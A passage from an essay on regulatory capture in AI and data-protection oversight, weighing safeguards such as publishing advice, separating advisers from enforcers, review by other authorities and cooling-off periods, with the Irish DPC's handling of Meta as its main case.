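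Small firms have more influence as a group, because a trade association can meet officials every month, as large companies do, and ask for lighter duties for its members. But lobbying for a change in the law, as ACT did over the AI Act, is not by itself capture.

A small firm in a sandbox also works much more closely with its regulator than one that calls a help desk. The regulator has chosen the firm, publicised it and spent months on it, so officials may not want it to fail. If they overlook a fault for that reason, the public suffers just as it would from capture. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is capture only if the firm pushed for it. The remedy is to have somebody else inspect the product.

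Advising large companies at length also leaves officials less time to advise small ones. If ten meetings each take four officials half a day, including preparation, they use 20 working days, enough to answer ten small firms' questions at two days each. Large companies' products affect more people, so the time may still be well spent, as the ICO presumably judged when it admitted Meta to its sandbox. But a regulator that justifies its advice by the needs of small firms should publish how much of that advice goes to them.

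### Safeguards

Moss and Carpenter say research on preventing capture is at an early stage. Most of the evidence they review comes from case studies of American agencies that write and enforce rules, so it applies only indirectly to advice.

If the DPC had published its feedback to Facebook in early 2018, noyb could have challenged it at once, and Facebook could not have exaggerated it in court. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and invite comments, which helps journalists and campaigners monitor those agencies. Researchers have found that US mine-safety regulators enforced the rules more aggressively after well-publicised disasters. This suggests that public attention can counteract an industry's influence, but the research did not test whether publishing advice has the same effect.

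Publishing a regulator's advice to companies may put off small firms that already fear the regulator. For these firms, it would usually be enough to publish the legal answer without the company's name, as Britain's AI and Digital Hub did. A large company that meets the regulator ten times needs anonymity less, and outsiders could probably identify it anyway. The regulator could publish the dates, topics and advice from its meetings with such a company and leave out only trade secrets.

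**Separating advisers from enforcers.** The DPC said that its consultations were entirely separate from its inquiries, and that its investigators worked independently of the commissioner who made the decision. But noyb still called the process "structurally biased" because the DPC was reviewing its own advice. Separate teams can keep investigators from seeing what a small firm tells advisers in confidence, but they do less to prevent bias if both teams report to the same leaders, who may want to defend the advice.

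The Irish case is good evidence for review by other authorities as a safeguard, because the Board corrected the DPC's legal error regardless of what had caused it. Economists have also argued that dividing power among regulators makes collusion harder, since a company has to win over several of them. But the Board's correction took more than four years and depended on a campaign group with the lawyers to pursue a complaint. Nobody is likely to pursue one over a help desk's answer to a 15-person company. A second authority could instead check a random sample of answers each year.

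Dividing responsibility among agencies can spread scarce experts too thinly. Moss and Carpenter note that in complex industries it may leave each agency with less expertise and more dependent on the companies for information.

Sweeney's withdrawal from Meta cases removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it leaves only two commissioners to decide cases about one of the largest companies the DPC oversees. A cooling-off period, during which officials may not join companies they regulated, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But it would also make it harder for AI regulators to recruit scarce specialists.

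Regulators could instead offer specialists a full career in government, so that they don't have to go to industry for their next job. A comparison of four US agencies in Carpenter and Moss's book found that the three dealing with food, medicines and public health had built up their own scientific expertise and were more independent of industry than the fourth, the federal firearms bureau. With so few agencies, other differences between them could explain the gap.

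### What regulators learn from contact

Regulators could prevent some kinds of capture by avoiding companies altogether, but they would then know little about the industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in complex fields even a well-meaning regulator may need information that only the industry has. The regulator's decisions may then favour the industry and still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

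The DPC says that its consultations showed it which legal grounds companies were considering, that it briefed the other EU regulators several times, and that it proposed joint guidelines because it saw potential problems with the contract ground. If so, the consultations gave regulators across the EU early warning of the practice that the Board later rejected.

A regulator can reduce its dependence on one company's account by also talking to others. Moss and Carpenter suggest academic advisory boards, stronger representation for consumers, and an official whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Before advising the hiring-software company, an AI authority could ask a group that represents job applicants what tends to go wrong with these tools. The group might describe faults that the company doesn't know about or has no reason to mention.
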